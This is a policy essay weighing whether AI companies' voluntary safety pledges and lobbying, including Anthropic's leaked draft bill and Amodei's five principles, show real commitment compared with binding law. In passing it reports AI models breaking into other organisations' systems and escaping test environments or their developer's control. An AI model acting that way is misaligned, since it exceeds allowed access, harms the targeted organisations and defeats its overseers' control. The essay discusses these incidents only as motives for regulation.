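The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September took on no legal risk of this sort. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and President Trump. The companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release. The controls are supposed to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep models from hacking other systems. Each company also promised to give an internal team the power to check that the controls work, and to involve outside auditors and a board committee.

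The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not backed by a statute, and no agency can fine a company for breaking it. A president's signature on a pledge doesn't create a legal duty. Customers and rivals could not sue over a breach, because the companies promised nothing to anyone in particular.

The accord is also weak evidence of commitment. Several signatories' own models had just broken into other organisations' systems, so those companies had reason to tighten internal controls whether or not they signed. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks earlier. Nvidia mostly sells chips to the other signatories, and the promises would change nothing for much of its business.

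A signatory could still make parts of the accord enforceable. If it copied the promises into its SB 53 framework, California could penalise a breach. If it falsely told customers that its outside auditor had approved its controls, an attorney general could call that deception. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

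### Reading lobbying as a signal

A company that asks for a law restricting itself seems to be accepting a cost. How large the cost is depends on what the law does to its rivals and on whether it is likely to pass:

expected cost of support = chance that support gets the law passed × (cost of complying − profit gained from rivals).

Suppose a law would cost Anthropic $500 million but also restrict its competitors, so that customers worth $700 million in profit moved to Anthropic. Anthropic would gain $200 million, so it should support the law even if it cared nothing about safety. If no customers moved, its support would be better evidence that it cared about safety, but only if that support could affect whether the law passed. If there were a 5% chance that its support got the law passed, the expected cost would be only $25 million, which a company might be willing to spend on its reputation.

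Until recently a strict federal law looked unlikely. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. The odds are improving because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to resist. Anthropic's requests in 2027 will therefore be better evidence of its commitment to legal limits than those it made in 2026.

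### Amodei's five principles

The November essay proposes five elements for a law that would apply only to frontier AI companies (details in Diario TI). The right-hand column below is an estimate of how much each element would add to what Anthropic already does.

| Principle | What the law would require | Extra cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever a company starts to train or internally use a new frontier model | Small, since it has begun doing this |
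| Testing and audits | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases, training or internal use | Possibly very large |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision | Small, since METR is already there |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Larger than its own 14 days |
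| Pacing | No training or deployment above set capability thresholds without matching progress on safety | Unknown, since the essay gives no thresholds |

Anthropic's support for embedded evaluators and risk assessments is weak evidence of commitment, because a law would mainly bring rivals up to its own practice. Support for the power to block is stronger evidence, because that power can hurt Anthropic's own sales, as its 18-day shutdown of two models in June showed.

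InfoCom reported that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new rules. This is probably the hardest part of the proposal to explain as self-interest, because a company that accepts regulation would normally want a guarantee that compliance protects it from lawsuits. Brakel (2026) had warned governments in September against giving AI companies that kind of protection, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute.

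Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's CEO says federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Six weeks earlier, the company was asking Congress for something else.

### The leaked draft bill

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also have overridden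 some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Under the draft, outside evaluators needed no licence and could take payment from the developers they assessed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Critics considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

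Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because it was still working out how to put the newer ideas about pacing into legal language. He said the thresholds came from existing California law and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left states free to regulate as they liked. He promised to rewrite the wording on state law. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded. He argued that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, so Anthropic must have been roughly content with this one.

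Mowshowitz also pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. Cimino said the draft would separately have required developers to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems, so the government would have learned of a similar incident but might have been unable to stop the model. But the draft did let a court halt a model's use inside the company, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement on earlier proposals.

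The draft is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the essay, because the company wrote it for a few congressional offices and did not expect the public to read it. The most burdensome of the five principles were missing from the draft or weak. Diario TI reported that Bullock concluded the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever it writes in its essays. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic asked for what it thought could pass, then asked for more when the election changed the odds. The essay moved closer to the critics' positions on licensing evaluators and on state law. If Anthropic's next bill contains the 60-day wait and a usable power to block, the charitable reading will look right.

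### Records on named bills, and political money

A company's position on a specific bill is more informative than a general call for regulation, because the bill specifies what the company would have to do. Newsom vetoed SB 53's tougher predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024. OpenAI had opposed it. Anthropic had asked for substantial changes, including less power for the state to act before harm occurred, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

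An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly recorded Anthropic in support, while several industry associations opposed the bill or wanted amendments. Supporting the bill did not require much of Anthropic, because the company already published a framework and the legislature had weakened the bill after industry lobbying, as *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported. But it did put Anthropic at odds with its own industry and with a hostile administration in Washington.

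OpenAI has asked for national rules more often than it has backed strict ones. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had joined comparable European or federal arrangements. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national regulation, and Altman also asked the government to help negotiate a slowdown with China. By contrast, according to Diario TI, OpenAI's November essay relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role. A national law would restrict OpenAI further if it went beyond the state laws, but would benefit the company if it replaced them with weaker requirements.

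Political donations are easier to count but not much easier to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, about half a day's revenue at the time, to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the founding donors to Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with more than $100 million and prefers a single national standard to differing state laws. He gave personally, so the donation is evidence about him more than about the company. Still, someone who wanted strict rules soon would probably not have chosen that group.

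Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes. He took this as a sign that opposing regulation was becoming less popular. Meta might also have decided that the money was not winning races.

### Is regulation a way to shut out rivals?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to turn the rules to its advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve this. Le Pogam's complaint about incumbents with large legal teams is a version of the same charge.

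Amodei's proposal exempts smaller companies, which answers the simplest form of the objection, but the exemption doesn't help a challenger that has just reached the frontier. If compliance cost every covered company $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend 0.07% of its revenue, while a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10%. Legislators could reduce the difference by charging fees in proportion to revenue and having the government pay for part of the testing.

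Capture can also make rules too lax. An evaluator who depends on developers for work has a reason to go easy on them, so Bullock's point about licensing matters more than it may seem. The draft bill at least partly addressed Le Pogam's other worry, about who controls the regulators, by requiring officials to justify a ban in court. That requirement makes abuse harder, but it also slows emergency action.

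Capture is unlikely to explain the position of the progressive critics, who want Congress to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill would rule out most of Anthropic's business plan, so the company's opposition is what one would expect from either a cynical company or a sincere one that believes a careful developer should stay at the frontier.

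### What voluntary limits do better

Companies can act much faster than legislators. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models within days of the September incident. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. A law written in 2021 could not have mentioned agents that break out of a test environment, but a company can rewrite its policy the week after one does.

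Developers also know details that legislators don't, such as which internal tools would let a model speed up research. And they can try a limit before anyone else has to follow it. If Anthropic's own 14-day wait turns out to delay security repairs, the company can fix the rule in a month. Congress might take years to correct the same mistake, or never correct it.

Governments can sometimes act quickly, as the Commerce Department's restriction in June showed. Mowshowitz argues that this is a reason for a formal law, because officials already block models when they feel they must, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with American allies. A defined procedure, he argues, would at least let a company challenge the decision quickly.

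### What binding rules do better

A 60-day wait would put each frontier developer at much less of a disadvantage if the law made its rivals wait too. Binding every developer would also remove the usual excuse for an exit clause. Amodei compares AI with aviation and medicines, where nobody relies on a manufacturer's goodwill.

A limit is also harder to abandon once it is written into law. Anthropic's board could give up the unilateral pause by approving a new document. In 2025, the technology industry's allies in Congress tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years. They shortened the suspension to five years, added exceptions and tied it to broadband funding, but the Senate still voted 99–1 to remove it, according to LawAI. Attempts to override state law have continued, however, and New York's experience shows that a legislature can remove the expensive part of a law before it applies.

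Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to stop at any capability level it has not chosen itself. A developer with a weak framework can therefore comply fully and still be more dangerous than one that breaks a strict framework. The threat of a court order, or of a damages claim after a disaster, probably influences a company's decisions more than fines it earns back in minutes.

A law is weakest outside the jurisdiction that passed it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company puts a model on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model that an American developer uses only inside its own laboratories, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. A company can also sell a model in the United States first and in Europe later. Similarly, an American waiting period would not slow a Chinese developer.

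Amodei proposes blocking chip sales to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies can go slower. This would protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public, and it assumes the controls work. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Until something like that exists, each country has to take the other's restraint largely on trust.
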